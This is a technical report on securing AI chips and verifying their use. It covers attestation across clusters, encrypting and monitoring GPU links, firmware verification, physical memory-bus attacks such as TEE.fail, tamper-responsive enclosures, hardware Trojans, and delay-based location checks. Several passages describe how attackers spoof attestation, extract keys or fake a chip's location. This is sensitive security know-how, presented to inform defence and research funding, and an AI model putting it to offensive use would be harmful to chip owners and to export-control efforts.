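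Collecting 10,000 valid reports would not provide that evidence. An intruder who controlled the operator's systems could place a compromised machine in the cluster and forward its attestation requests to a genuine machine elsewhere, which would return validly signed replies. To prevent this, each device has to tie its report to the encryption keys it uses with its neighbours, so that a machine using another's report cannot read the traffic. Doing this for every pair of 10,000 GPUs would take about 50 million key agreements, so a practical design has to group devices and let one part of the cluster attest to the state of another. A compromised group leader could then send false reports about its whole group.

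Rare faults also become routine in a large cluster. If each of 10,000 GPUs has a 99.99 per cent chance of passing its check on a given day, the chance that all of them pass is 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, or about 37 per cent. A rule that stops the job whenever one device fails would therefore stop it on most days, while a rule that ignores a few failures could let a compromised device go unnoticed. The cluster needs a way to isolate a failed device, replace it and continue, and a plan for outages of Nvidia's revocation or reference service.

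Even a perfect set of reports may miss an attack that exploits a bug in running code, because the hashes describe the software at the time the device measured it. The hashes also leave out things that a developer or government may care about. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026), for example, seeks evidence that extends from the hardware to model weights and AI agents.

Vendors are extending confidential computing beyond the single chip. The server that Gu and colleagues tested did not support it across several GPUs, but by June 2026 the Blackwell benchmark ran it across eight. That benchmark did not measure how long attestation took. Confidential computing is a finished product for a single GPU but is closer to TRL 3 or 4 for a cluster of mixed equipment.

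A convincing demonstration would need a few hundred GPUs and equipment from more than one vendor. An independent team would plant altered firmware, a forwarded report and an unapproved switch, and the system would have to find all three. The system would also have to replace a failed server without restarting the job, and report how much time the checks added.

### Encrypting and watching the links

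Inside a server, Nvidia's GPUs exchange data over a fast connection called NVLink. In the Blackwell benchmark, encrypting this traffic slowed simple copies between GPUs by 11 to 18 per cent. For the operation that training uses to combine results from all the GPUs, the paper reports a loss of 10 per cent, but its measurements of 185 gigabytes per second without encryption and 156 with it imply 16 per cent. Short messages slowed the most, with their delay rising from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds.

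The difficulty is greater between servers. Large clusters normally let a network card read GPU memory directly, without involving the CPU. Confidential mode blocks this because the network card is outside the protected zone. Data must instead go from the GPU to its CPU, across the network to the other server's CPU, and then to the second GPU. It is encrypted each time it moves between a CPU and a GPU. One CPU core per GPU handles the encryption, at about 10 gigabytes per second. The benchmark did not measure the effect on work spread across servers, so how much confidential mode slows training at full scale is still unknown.

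A standard called TDISP would let a network card join the protected zone and restore direct transfers. The machine in the benchmark did not yet have the hardware and drivers for it. As with faster encryption between chips, vendors will probably finish that work without much public money.

There is less commercial demand for monitoring, and encryption makes it harder. A security team watching encrypted links for stolen weights can't read the traffic, but it can still see the size, timing and destination of each transfer, which may be enough to detect theft if it monitors the right place. A model with a trillion one-byte parameters occupies a terabyte. At 156 gigabytes per second, it moves between GPUs in about six seconds, among similar legitimate traffic. Over a one-gigabit internet connection, it takes more than two hours. Ordinary answers to users are small by comparison, so a limit on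 outgoing data could delay a thief for days. However, a patient thief could compress the weights or hide them among normal answers.

Encryption within a server is commercially available, at TRL 8 or 9. Protected direct transfer between servers is perhaps at TRL 5 or 6. Monitoring that works on encrypted AI traffic is at about TRL 3, though conventional network monitoring is far more mature. A monitoring project should run real training and serving jobs on a test cluster while a separate team tries to smuggle out a model of known size. It would report how much of the model got out before the alarm, how many false alarms occurred per week, and how much the monitor slowed the jobs. The monitor must not create a new way to read the traffic.

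### Proving that firmware is correct

All the protections described so far depend on firmware. Testing can find mistakes in firmware but cannot rule them out, because even a function that takes two 64-bit numbers has more than 10³⁸ possible inputs, too many to test. In formal verification, engineers write down precisely what the code should do, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that it does so for every input. For a root of trust, they might specify that no sequence of commands from the host causes the processor to run code without a valid signature.

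Formal verification works on small programs. In 2009, after years of specialist work, an Australian team published a machine-checked proof of correctness for seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C code. Nvidia writes some security firmware in SPARK, a programming language with tools that can prove the absence of certain errors, such as writing outside the intended memory. These proofs are valuable, but code without such errors can still accept the wrong signature.

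Outsiders can do little about Nvidia's firmware because they lack the code and a specification. Gu and colleagues could not establish which internal processor performs attestation, because a talk by Nvidia engineers and the company's patents identify different ones. The researchers also catalogued 1,588 types of command that the driver can send to the GPU's management processor. A full proof would have to cover each of them, alone and in combination. A sensible project would start with the much smaller code that runs first and checks signatures.

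A proof also holds only if its assumptions do. Proofs usually assume that the processor follows its manual and that memory keeps the values written to it, but Rowhammer breaks the second assumption. They normally don't cover timing leaks either. Critics of formal verification add that firmware changes often and that each change can invalidate months of work. This objection is weak for the first code of a root of trust, which never changes, so a mistake in it would be permanent.

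Formal verification is in everyday use for small kernels and cryptographic routines, but it is at roughly TRL 3 for the complete boot and attestation firmware of an AI chip. A funded team would need to publish the specification, the code and the proof so that others could rerun the proof. The proof should cover the binary code that the chip executes, since a compiler can introduce errors. The team should also make a realistic change to the firmware and report how long the new proof took. Because a proof can be valid for the wrong specification, an attack team should test the finished device too.

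### Computing on encrypted data

Confidential computing decrypts data inside a protected area, whereas fully homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data without decrypting it. In a toy example, a customer wants a server to add 3 and 2 without learning either number. The customer multiplies each by 100, adds a small random error (4 and 5) and then adds a large secret mask (7,150 and 4,820). The server receives 7,454 and 5,025 and returns their sum, 12,479. The customer subtracts the two masks to get 509, rounds to 500 and divides by 100 to get 5.

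Real schemes derive the masks from a secret key and also support multiplication, which is enough to build any computation. But the error grows with each step, and in the toy example the answer is wrong once the error reaches 50. Before the error gets too large, the server has to refresh the data through bootstrapping, a slow procedure that carries out the decryption itself in encrypted form. The encrypted numbers also take up much more space than the originals, so memory becomes a bottleneck.

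DARPA's DPRIVE programme (Data Protection in Virtual Environments) set out to build hardware that would bring encrypted computation much closer to ordinary speed. In 2021 the agency chose teams led by Duality Technologies, Galois, Intel and SRI International. Intel's work led to a chip called Heracles, which applies each instruction to 8,192 numbers at once. Intel presented the chip at a leading chip conference in 2026. *Theodosian* (2025), a study of memory bottlenecks in encrypted computation, cites the conference paper. DPRIVE helped to take the field from designs on paper to a manufactured chip, which is a solid result for a research programme, but it does not show that anyone can serve a large language model this way at a reasonable price.

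Other researchers doubt that a special chip is the best route, or at least look for cheaper ones. *Leveraging ASIC AI Chips for Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) explores using existing AI chips for this kind of encryption. *OptiPrime* (2026) changes both the hardware and the cryptographic protocol for private inference, in which a customer gets a model's answer without revealing the question. A new chip has to beat these options as well as an ordinary CPU, while AI chips continue to improve every year without DARPA's support.

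The technique also does not protect the model's weights if only the customer's prompt is encrypted, so an attacker on the server can still steal them. Encrypting the weights as well is simple when one party owns both the prompt and the weights, but harder when the customer and the developer distrust each other. In its basic form, the encryption also does not prove that the server ran the promised model.

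Confidential computing reduces the output of well-configured B200s by 1 to 20 per cent, whereas even a tenfold slowdown from encrypted computation would leave 10,000 chips doing the work of 1,000. Encrypted computation is therefore most promising for small, very sensitive tasks, such as a query to a medical database. Accelerators for it are at about technology readiness level (TRL) 4 to 6, and encrypted inference on large language models is at TRL 2 or 3. An encrypted computation project that seeks AI chip security funding should have to run a complete language model, state who holds the keys, and compare its time, energy and cost per token with those of the same model under confidential computing on a current GPU.

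## What is unsolved when the attacker holds the chip or helped to make it?

An attacker who holds the chip has years to work on it, while a network intruder may have only hours before somebody notices. Someone with the chip can also disconnect it from anything that would report an attack. According to O'Gara and colleagues, the laboratory tools that image a chip's circuits, or alter them after manufacture, are getting cheaper. Attackers can also use the methods that factories use to find faults, and they can buy many copies of the same chip and ruin dozens while learning how to break into one.

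The first successful attack on a chip is expensive, but later ones are cheaper. If working out an attack costs *F* and repeating it costs *m* per chip, then attacking *n* chips costs *F* + *nm*. Suppose that *F* is $10 million and the attacker wants 10,000 chips. If *m* is $500, the total is $15 million, or $1,500 per chip, which is little compared with the price of a data-centre GPU. If *m* is $20,000, the total is $210 million. When many chips are at stake, a defence should therefore aim to raise *m*, but nobody has published a figure for it. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II*, a technical study of a verification proposal called flexHEG, think that state-backed attackers can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, but find the cost per device difficult to estimate.

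### Three cheap attacks on server memory

If every chip of a given model held the same secret, extracting it from one chip would expose them all. Manufacturers avoid this by giving each chip its own key. Nvidia, for example, burns one into each GPU, so it can revoke a stolen key without affecting other chips. But it has to learn of the theft first. Until then, the thief can use one genuine key to sign reports for any number of machines, unless the customer knows which chip to expect.

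In 2025 three academic studies showed how cheaply someone with access to a server can reach such secrets.

| Study | Universities | Server memory | Reported equipment cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven and Birmingham | DDR4 (older) | Under €50 |
| WireTap | Georgia Tech and Purdue | DDR4 | At most $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech and Purdue | DDR5 (current) | Under $1,000 |

The Battering RAM figure comes from KU Leuven, and the WireTap figure is the top of a range that Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) gives for both DDR4 attacks. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) compares the cost of its own attack with an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for this kind of equipment. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) notes that the TEE.fail attacker also needs control of the server's operating system. A dishonest data-centre operator has both that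 control and physical access to the server.

In all three cases, the memory encryption that server CPUs use for confidential computing failed. An older Intel design for personal computers protected up to 512 megabytes and detected altered or replayed data. To cover a terabyte, the server version dropped those checks and used deterministic encryption, in which the same data can produce the same encrypted result. An observer who cannot decrypt the memory can still see when a value repeats, and Chuang and colleagues showed that these repeats can reveal a key. They call for research into memory encryption that covers a terabyte without this weakness.

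TEE.fail extracted an Intel attestation key from a machine that Intel's checks rated as fully trusted and up to date. An attacker with that key could sign reports for computers with no protection at all. TEE.fail also passed Nvidia's attestation by presenting a report from a GPU in a different computer, while the workload ran unprotected. The GPU's security was intact, but nothing tied its report to the machine that presented it. A third demonstration targeted a blockchain network whose machines all share one master key, and obtained that key by attacking a single machine.

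Both CPU vendors replied that they do not promise protection against such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier position that such physical attacks are out of scope. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel also indicated that no update can change the memory encryption in its current CPUs. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no planned mitigations, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same answer to the team behind Battering RAM. However, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) lists updates against a different physical attack that the company also considers outside its threat model, so a vendor may still fix an out-of-scope attack when updates can address it.

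The vendors' position is reasonable when a customer trusts the cloud company to guard its building. It does not help a customer who distrusts that company, or a government that wants evidence from a chip whose owner may be cheating.

Nvidia promises more protection against physical attacks than the CPU vendors do. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), an Nvidia white paper, puts "basic physical attacks" in scope and "sophisticated" ones out of scope. Its examples of basic attacks include spying on the server's DDR memory, but it leaves the protection of that memory to the CPU vendors, who exclude the same attacks. For a customer who combines an Nvidia GPU with an Intel or AMD CPU, Nvidia's promise therefore depends on protection that the CPU vendor has declined to promise.

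The GPU's own memory is harder to reach because it sits inside the chip package, but on the H100 it is unencrypted. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) compares the cost of running language models on protected CPUs and GPUs. It reports that the next generation, Blackwell, encrypts this memory, but its team could not rent a Blackwell machine to test. Nertney and Mandakolathur mention keys that encrypt and decrypt GPU memory, but do not distinguish there between Blackwell and Hopper, the older generation that includes the H100. An outside laboratory could settle whether Blackwell encrypts its memory.

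Academic designs often exclude physical attacks too. *PAL*M* (2026), which uses an H100 to attest to properties of AI models, puts memory probing and swapped GPUs out of scope. Public funders could fill this gap, because vendors have little reason to fund research on attacks they have already excluded. The Research Foundation – Flanders and a Flemish cybersecurity programme, for example, helped fund Battering RAM.

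### Seals, enclosures and physical fingerprints

Some developers want protection against much stronger attackers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a non-profit group that works with AI companies, assumes an operation equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It calls for tamper protection around the processor cores and memory where data is unencrypted, and for the GPU to control access to its own memory, which Blackwell relies on the CPU to do. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, removes the CPU from the parts that a customer has to trust. This would limit the damage from a CPU failure like TEE.fail, but an attacker could still target the accelerator itself.

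The simplest defence against tampering is a tamper-evident seal, but whether it is enough depends on how many devices the attacker needs to open. Suppose an inspector checks 300 randomly chosen GPUs out of 10,000, and every broken seal is obvious. The inspector has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one opened GPU if the owner has opened 100, but only a 3 per cent chance if the owner has opened one to copy its key. Seals therefore suit rules that are worth breaking only if the owner can modify many chips. Skilled attackers can also defeat some seals, and Petrie and Aarne mention that this apparently happened to seals from the Cold War.

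Cameras can cover the time between inspections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that both sides of an agreement monitor a data centre's entrances, and rates this as feasible within two years because data centres usually have fences and cameras already. Inspectors would probably install their own cameras inside, pointed at the chips. Installing cameras is far quicker than designing a new enclosure, but the host has to let foreign inspectors in.

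A tamper-responsive enclosure detects tampering and responds to it without an inspector. In one design, a fine conductive mesh runs through the walls, and a circuit continuously measures its electrical resistance or capacitance, which changes if someone drills or cuts into it. Other designs send radio waves around the inside of the box and watch for changes in the echo, or add sensors for temperature, voltage and radiation. When a reading leaves its normal range, the device responds, ideally within milliseconds. A battery keeps the sensors running when the power is off, so an attacker can't disable them by unplugging the device.

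To protect a model, the device only has to erase its keys and data. Erasing a key may not be enough to stop an owner from breaking a rule, since the owner would still have a working processor. In that case, the enclosure has to disable the chip permanently. Petrie and Aarne suggest burning out vital circuits with stored electrical charge, a mechanism that engineers could add to existing accelerators. Another option is to place one-time switches throughout the chip, which is harder to bypass but requires a new chip design.

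A physically unclonable function (PUF) derives a key from small, random differences that arise in manufacturing. The usual kind measures memory cells on the chip. It gives the chip an identity without storing a key, but it does not show whether someone has opened the enclosure around the chip. Another kind measures the walls of the enclosure. If someone damages them, the measurements change and the device can no longer rebuild its key. The device needs no battery because it stores no key that someone could steal while the power is off.

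Enclosure PUFs have their own weaknesses:

- Rebuilding the key can take seconds, so a running device still needs active sensors to respond to a fast attack.
- The key exists inside the chip while the device uses it, and an attacker with the right probe might read it then.
- The measurements drift with heat and age. The device has to tolerate some change, and a careful intrusion might stay within that tolerance.
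- Losing the key stops an owner from using the chip only if the chip needs something that the key unlocks. If that is firmware common to all chips, one leak from the manufacturer would make the protection useless everywhere.

### Heat, repair and false alarms

Strong enclosures already exist for small devices. Petrie and Aarne count four products, from IBM and Private Machines, that have the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for cryptographic modules. Nobody has publicly broken any of these four, although researchers broke an older IBM device.

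A GPU is much harder to enclose because it gives off so much heat, up to 1,200 watts for Nvidia's B200. A protective layer between the chip and its cooler has to be very thin and conduct heat very well. If the enclosure surrounds the cooler too, air or liquid has to cross the boundary. For air, Petrie and Aarne suggest metal-coated foam that gives no straight path for a tool, with radio sensing to detect changes in its shape. For liquid, the coolant inside could stay in a closed loop and pass its heat to a second loop outside. These ideas are at about TRL 2 or 3 for a working GPU.

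Small enclosures are less likely to need repair. If 5 per cent of GPUs fail each year and technicians may never open a sealed unit, a box of eight GPUs has a 34 per cent chance of at least one failure within a year, and a rack of 72 has a 98 per cent chance. Designers can add spare GPUs to keep the unit working. This is easier in Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, where all the chips connect through central switches, than in Google's grid layout, where a dead chip leaves a gap in the network. However, a rack-sized enclosure is quicker to develop because it does not have to fit tightly around a particular chip.

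A false alarm is annoying if the device erases a key that its owner can replace, but expensive if the device destroys itself. Consider a data centre with 10,000 individually enclosed GPUs worth $30,000 each. If each enclosure gives a false alarm once every ten years on average, the data centre will have 1,000 a year. If each one destroyed a GPU, the data centre would lose $30 million of hardware a year. To reduce that to $300,000, the average enclosure would have to run for 1,000 years between false alarms. Engineers can't test a single enclosure for that long, so they would have to run thousands at once or speed up ageing with extra heat and vibration.

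Chips also become harder to protect as they age. Batteries run down, even while a chip sits in a warehouse, and attackers keep learning for as long as a design is in use. O'Gara and colleagues think the short upgrade cycle of AI chips helps somewhat, because attackers have to start again if a new generation arrives every two years and fixes known flaws. This helps less against a state that keeps old chips running, and does not help at all once someone has copied a secret whose value outlasts the chip.

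Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would tolerate 1 to 2 per cent extra cost in ordinary circumstances, 5 per cent if a regulation required it and 20 per cent with high-level political support. They estimate that hardware built into new accelerators would displace unprotected chips at the frontier 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work. An enclosure that fits existing servers could arrive sooner, but it might be easier to separate from the chip.

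### Attacks during manufacture

All these defences assume that the chip contained nothing malicious when it left the factory. A modern chip contains circuit blocks from several companies, and other companies make, package and ship it. An attacker at any of these stages might add a malicious circuit, often called a hardware Trojan, that leaks a key or disables a check when it receives a particular signal. Someone later in the supply chain might substitute a counterfeit part or load altered firmware.

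Altered firmware is the easiest of the three to catch, because secure boot and attestation check for it. Both can fail if the attacker has the signing key or disturbs the chip while it checks a signature. Neither can reveal a malicious circuit, because a chip with an extra circuit can still report the correct hash for its firmware.

Per-device keys also help against counterfeits, since a copied chip without a genuine key cannot produce a valid report. But a buyer may get a genuine processor on a board whose other parts have been substituted. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for AI data centres. They suggest component pairing, in which parts check one another's identities and do not work in a new combination. However, pairing would also block some legitimate repairs.

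Malicious circuits are the hardest problem. O'Gara and colleagues note that as chips grow larger, it becomes harder for an attacker to find the right place for such circuits. It also becomes harder for a defender to find them afterwards. Defenders have three main ways to look for them.

Imaging compares a finished chip with its design files. In a German study from 2023, Puschner and colleagues made small changes to the designs of four chips, then tried to find the differences with an electron microscope. They found 37 of 40 changes. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, which had the smallest features, and today's AI chips use much finer processes. The team also had about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million circuit cells, or roughly one in 3,000. At the same rate, a chip with a billion cells would produce about 333,000 false alarms, and someone would have to examine each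 one. Imaging at this level also destroys the chip.

Electrical fingerprinting tests a chip without damaging it, by comparing its power use or signal delays with those of chips known to be genuine. In simulations from 2007, Agrawal and colleagues detected malicious circuits 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the main circuit. On the H100, which has 80 billion transistors, the same ratios correspond to 8 to 80 million transistors, and a useful malicious circuit can be far smaller. In 2016 a team at the University of Michigan built one that needed as little as a single logic gate. Fingerprinting is more promising for detecting counterfeits, because their behaviour differs across the whole chip.

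Design-time checks look for suspicious logic before manufacture. One such tool, FANCI, searches for wires that almost never affect a circuit's output. When Waksman and colleagues introduced it in 2013, it caught every malicious circuit they tried from a public collection, with few false alarms. A year later, another group designed circuits that it could not detect. A high detection rate on a fixed collection is therefore weak evidence that a tool will detect circuits from an attacker who has studied it. Work in this area continues in DARPA's AISS programme on automated secure chip design and at the University of Delaware. UDaily's *Stronger by design* reports that the Delaware project has National Science Foundation funding and will use AI to anticipate attacks during design. The team plans an open-source framework but has not yet reported detection rates. Design-time checks also cannot find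 a circuit that someone adds after the design goes to the manufacturer.

### Why a low false-alarm rate matters

Almost every chip is genuine, so even a good test can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a buyer tests 100,000 GPUs, of which 10 contain a malicious circuit, and the test catches 95 per cent of altered chips. These figures are assumptions, since nobody has published such rates for AI chips. The proportion of alarms that are false depends heavily on how often the test flags genuine chips.

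| False-alarm rate | Altered chips flagged | Genuine chips flagged | Share of flagged chips that are altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 100 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 9.5 | 10 | 49% |

Raising the detection rate from 95 to 100 per cent would barely change the last column if the false-alarm rate stayed at 1 per cent. The buyer would still have about 1,010 suspect chips. If imaging is the only way to confirm a suspicion, checking them all at $30,000 per chip would destroy about $30 million of mostly sound hardware. The buyer would probably start to ignore the alarms.

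A second test can reduce false alarms. If two tests each have a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent and their errors are unrelated, only 0.01 per cent of genuine chips fail both. But the errors are often related. A genuine chip that uses unusually little power because of normal manufacturing variation may look odd in both tests. A researcher who claims a low combined rate should measure it on real chips instead of multiplying the two rates.

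If the attacker altered the factory's master pattern, every chip made from it would contain the malicious circuit, so a buyer could destroy a handful in testing and learn about all the others. This approach doesn't work when only a few boards were altered in transit, because the buyer has to test every board and keep it in working order.

### Missing tests and missing laboratories

Buyers cannot currently compare tamper-resistant enclosures for AI hardware because no public benchmark exists. FIPS 140 ratings apply to cryptographic modules, and the modules' makers publish little about how the protections work, partly because secrecy is one of the defences. O'Gara and colleagues suggest extending the upper levels of FIPS 140 to cover side channels and high-performance chips.

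A useful benchmark would test enclosures on GPUs running at full power. An attack team would report its equipment, its working time and the cost of opening the first device, the tenth and the hundredth. These costs would finally give an estimate of *m*. The operator would report false alarms per thousand enclosures per year, how much the enclosures reduce cooling and the time to replace a failed part. The results could be published without disclosing the attack. For malicious circuits, the benchmark needs manufactured chips with hidden changes, and attackers who are allowed to redesign those changes after seeing the detector.

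Someone also has to do this work independently of the vendor. A university can buy an expensive GPU, but it may need to destroy dozens, and 50 at $30,000 each would cost $1.5 million, excluding salaries. Failed chips from data centres would be cheaper and good enough for practising how to open packages. But buying chips does not provide the internal documents, so the laboratory would still depend partly on the chip's designer.

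A laboratory that inspects chips by imaging depends on the vendor, because it needs the vendor's confidential design files as a reference. Without them, it could still compare chips from different batches, which might reveal a circuit that somebody added to some of the chips, but not one that is in all of them.

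## What is unsolved in proving where a chip is and what it computes?

A chip's owner can mislead an inspector without opening the chip. A false address or a report that omits a training run may be enough. Workload verification is much less advanced than location verification, partly because the speed of light limits the lies an owner can tell about where a chip is, while nothing similar limits lies about what it has computed.

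### Distance from delay

Shipping papers are easy to fake. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports that on 1 October 2026 the United States arrested a man accused of sending servers with over $300 million of GPUs to China, using documents that listed Malaysia and Singapore as the destinations. Location verification would give officials evidence from the chip itself.

In the most promising method, a trusted server at a known address (a landmark) sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns it, and the landmark measures the round-trip time *t*. The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the reply in advance. A signal that travels at speed *v* covers at most *vt* there and back, so the chip's distance *d* from the landmark is

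*d* ≤ *vt* / 2.

Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km in optical fibre. If a chip's reply reaches the landmark 10 milliseconds after the landmark sends its request, the chip is within 1,500 km at vacuum speed, or 1,000 km if the whole route is ordinary fibre. The larger limit is safer because someone trying to cheat could send part of the signal by radio, which travels nearly as fast as light in a vacuum.

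Suppose a chip in Kuala Lumpur answers a landmark in Singapore, about 300 km away, in 5 milliseconds. Because no signal travels faster than light, the chip must be within 750 km of Singapore. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 17 milliseconds. Each landmark's reply time limits the chip to a circle around that landmark, and with several landmarks, the chip must lie where all the circles overlap. An owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther from a landmark than it is, but cannot make it seem nearer. In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, considers delay harder to fake than GPS, though much less precise.

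Real networks are slower than light because cables take detours and routers hold data in queues. When the network is congested, a reply from the same chip in Kuala Lumpur might take 30 milliseconds. The circle then has a radius of 4,500 km and includes most of China, so the test is inconclusive, but this does not show that the chip has moved. Because congestion can only add time, the landmark can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply. If that is not enough, landmarks can be put closer to the data centres. If a data centre and its landmark are both 150 km from a border, the reply has to arrive within 1 millisecond to prove that the chip has not crossed it.

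That millisecond includes the time the chip takes to sign. A verifier could subtract a fixed allowance for signing, but a cheat who signs faster than the allowance could then hide some extra distance. If the allowance is 2 milliseconds and the cheat moves the key to a device that signs in half a millisecond, the cheat gains 1.5 milliseconds, or 225 km.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) gives an accuracy of about 20 miles at best, a figure it attributes to Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) by way of another news report. Under the formula, a reply would have to arrive within about 0.2 milliseconds to confirm that distance. Software can make more precise estimates by comparing a reply with typical delays in the region, but an owner can distort those estimates by adding delay.

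### Silent chips and stolen keys

A chip can respond to a location check only if it is switched on and connected. Honest owners keep spares in storage, send chips for repair and run some clusters without an internet connection. If 3 per cent of 10,000 honestly owned chips fail to respond in a given week, a smuggler can hide 100 diverted chips among those 300. Requiring every chip to respond once a month would help, but a chip could still respond on Monday and be taken out of the country on Friday. Somebody also has to decide what happens to owners whose chips keep failing to respond.

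A stolen key is a worse problem, because the timed reply only shows where the key is. If a small computer in Kuala Lumpur answers with the extracted key while the GPU works in Shenzhen, the measurement will be accurate, but the verifier will wrongly conclude that the GPU is in Kuala Lumpur.

Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying a GPU by its hardware characteristics instead of a stored key. The first version recognised GPUs with up to 100 per cent accuracy in small tests. But if one GPU in 10,000 resembled a given chip closely enough to pass for it, a smuggler with a stock of 100,000 would have about ten substitutes. The fingerprint also has to be part of the timed reply. Otherwise, a device near the landmark could answer quickly and a distant chip could supply the fingerprint later.

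### What CSET found

The most thorough comparison of location methods is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. Feldgoise explained the findings to Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026). The team compared physical inspections, inspections by mail or video, inventory software and three kinds of geolocation: GPS, timed signals, and estimates from the networks a chip connects to. They assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed signals met all four criteria, and all the others fell short on security.

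The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did. However, the scenarios all come from one model and share its assumptions. A cheap way to extract keys would change the comparison, because timed signals would then miss the chips that a visitor could see were gone. The team recommends keeping inspections as a supplement, especially for following up suspicious results. It also says nobody can know how much smuggling the checks would deter.

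Estimates of the cost of location verification vary, but all are low. IAPS put setup and several years of maintenance at under $1 million, with several dozen landmarks. A later IAPS estimate, reported in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, is for 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5–12.5 million a year. Spread over a million exported chips, the top figure is $12.50 per chip a year. Following up failed checks might well cost more. If 1 per cent of 100,000 correctly located chips failed each month, officials would have 1,000 cases a month to investigate.

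Supporters accept that the method is imperfect. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that it can still help officials decide where to send a small number of inspectors. Supporters and critics disagree about how soon it could be ready. Major changes to a chip's architecture usually take two to three years, but James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that Nvidia's processors already contain the necessary key. Transformer disclosed that the institute funds its publisher. IAPS thinks a working system could take as little as six months.

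### The missing field trial

Transformer mentions a demonstration on H100 chips, and Nvidia's customers already use its Fleet Intelligence software, but neither is a field trial against a dishonest chip owner. No outsider has checked Nvidia's count of the GPUs the software covers, according to Voltgrid News, and the company has not said which chip models its new requirement covers or when the requirement starts.

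It is also unclear how far the product relies on timing. Reuters reported that it does, but Nvidia's technical introduction does not mention timed replies. It describes a program on the host computer that collects health data and displays machines by the site where the customer enrolled them. Whether the product meets CSET's criteria depends on this distinction, because inventory software fails on security and timed signals do not.

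An independent trial would be cheap compared with the other projects in this field. Organisers could place a few hundred GPUs in known locations across several countries, move some, switch others off and give a test team the keys to a few. The system's operators would then have to say where each chip was, and the organisers would publish how many relocated chips the operators missed and how many chips they wrongly flagged.

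Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* calls methods for verifying a chip's location "mature". That may be fair when the chip's owner cooperates, since the technology readiness level (TRL) is then about 7, but TRL 3 or 4 seems more realistic if the owner can extract the chip's keys.

### Counting operations

A GPU that stays in Singapore could be serving an American company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China, as Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* therefore treats a chip's location, its user and its use as separate things to verify, of which use is the hardest.

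Regulators mostly measure compute use by counting arithmetic operations. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. But regulators depend on developers' own figures, as Ansari points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). With compute metering, the chip itself would count the operations.

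An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit format common in training. At 40 per cent of that rate, it does about 10²¹ operations in a month, so a training run of 10²⁵ operations needs almost 10,000 H100s for a month. One chip's operation count therefore shows very little about the size of a run. Measuring the run means adding up thousands of counts, avoiding counting the same work twice and establishing which chips were working on the same model.

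The cheapest design would adapt the counters that GPUs already have, but owners can reset those. Petrie's design, which nobody has manufactured, would spread about 10,000 small security blocks across the chip. Each block has an allowance that falls as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the block stops a piece of essential circuitry until the owner gets a new licence. At up to 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would take up to about 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of an H100. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block is enough once designers add protection against side channels and voltage attacks.

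### Signed records and repeated samples

A count does not show which model the chips trained, but a record of the run, kept by the developer, could. In proof-of-learning, a method Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021, the developer regularly saves the model's weights and notes which data the model trains on next. A checker loads one saved copy, repeats the training up to the next copy and compares the results.

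Yonadav Shavit extended this idea to regulation. In his proposal, the chip's firmware periodically hashes the weights in memory and stores the hash or sends it to a trusted server. Inspectors later pick some chips and ask the developer to match every hash to a declared training run. The developer cannot rewrite the history, because the hashes would no longer match. The two sides rerun chosen segments of the training on a cluster both trust, so the weights do not have to go to the inspectors' own machines.

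Suppose a developer splits a training run into 1,000 segments and inspectors repeat 50 of them, chosen at random, using 5 per cent of the original computation. The inspectors have a better than 99 per cent chance of repeating at least one falsified segment if the developer falsified 100, but only about a 40 per cent chance if it falsified ten. The developer also has to store a copy of the model for each segment. A trillion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter takes 2 terabytes, so 1,000 copies take 2 petabytes, not counting the extra data needed to resume training.

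The comparison is harder than it sounds because computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the result. If a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100, adds 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. GPUs split long sums among thousands of small processors, and the order of addition can vary with the chip model, the software and the amount of other work. In training, each step builds on the last, so tiny differences can grow.

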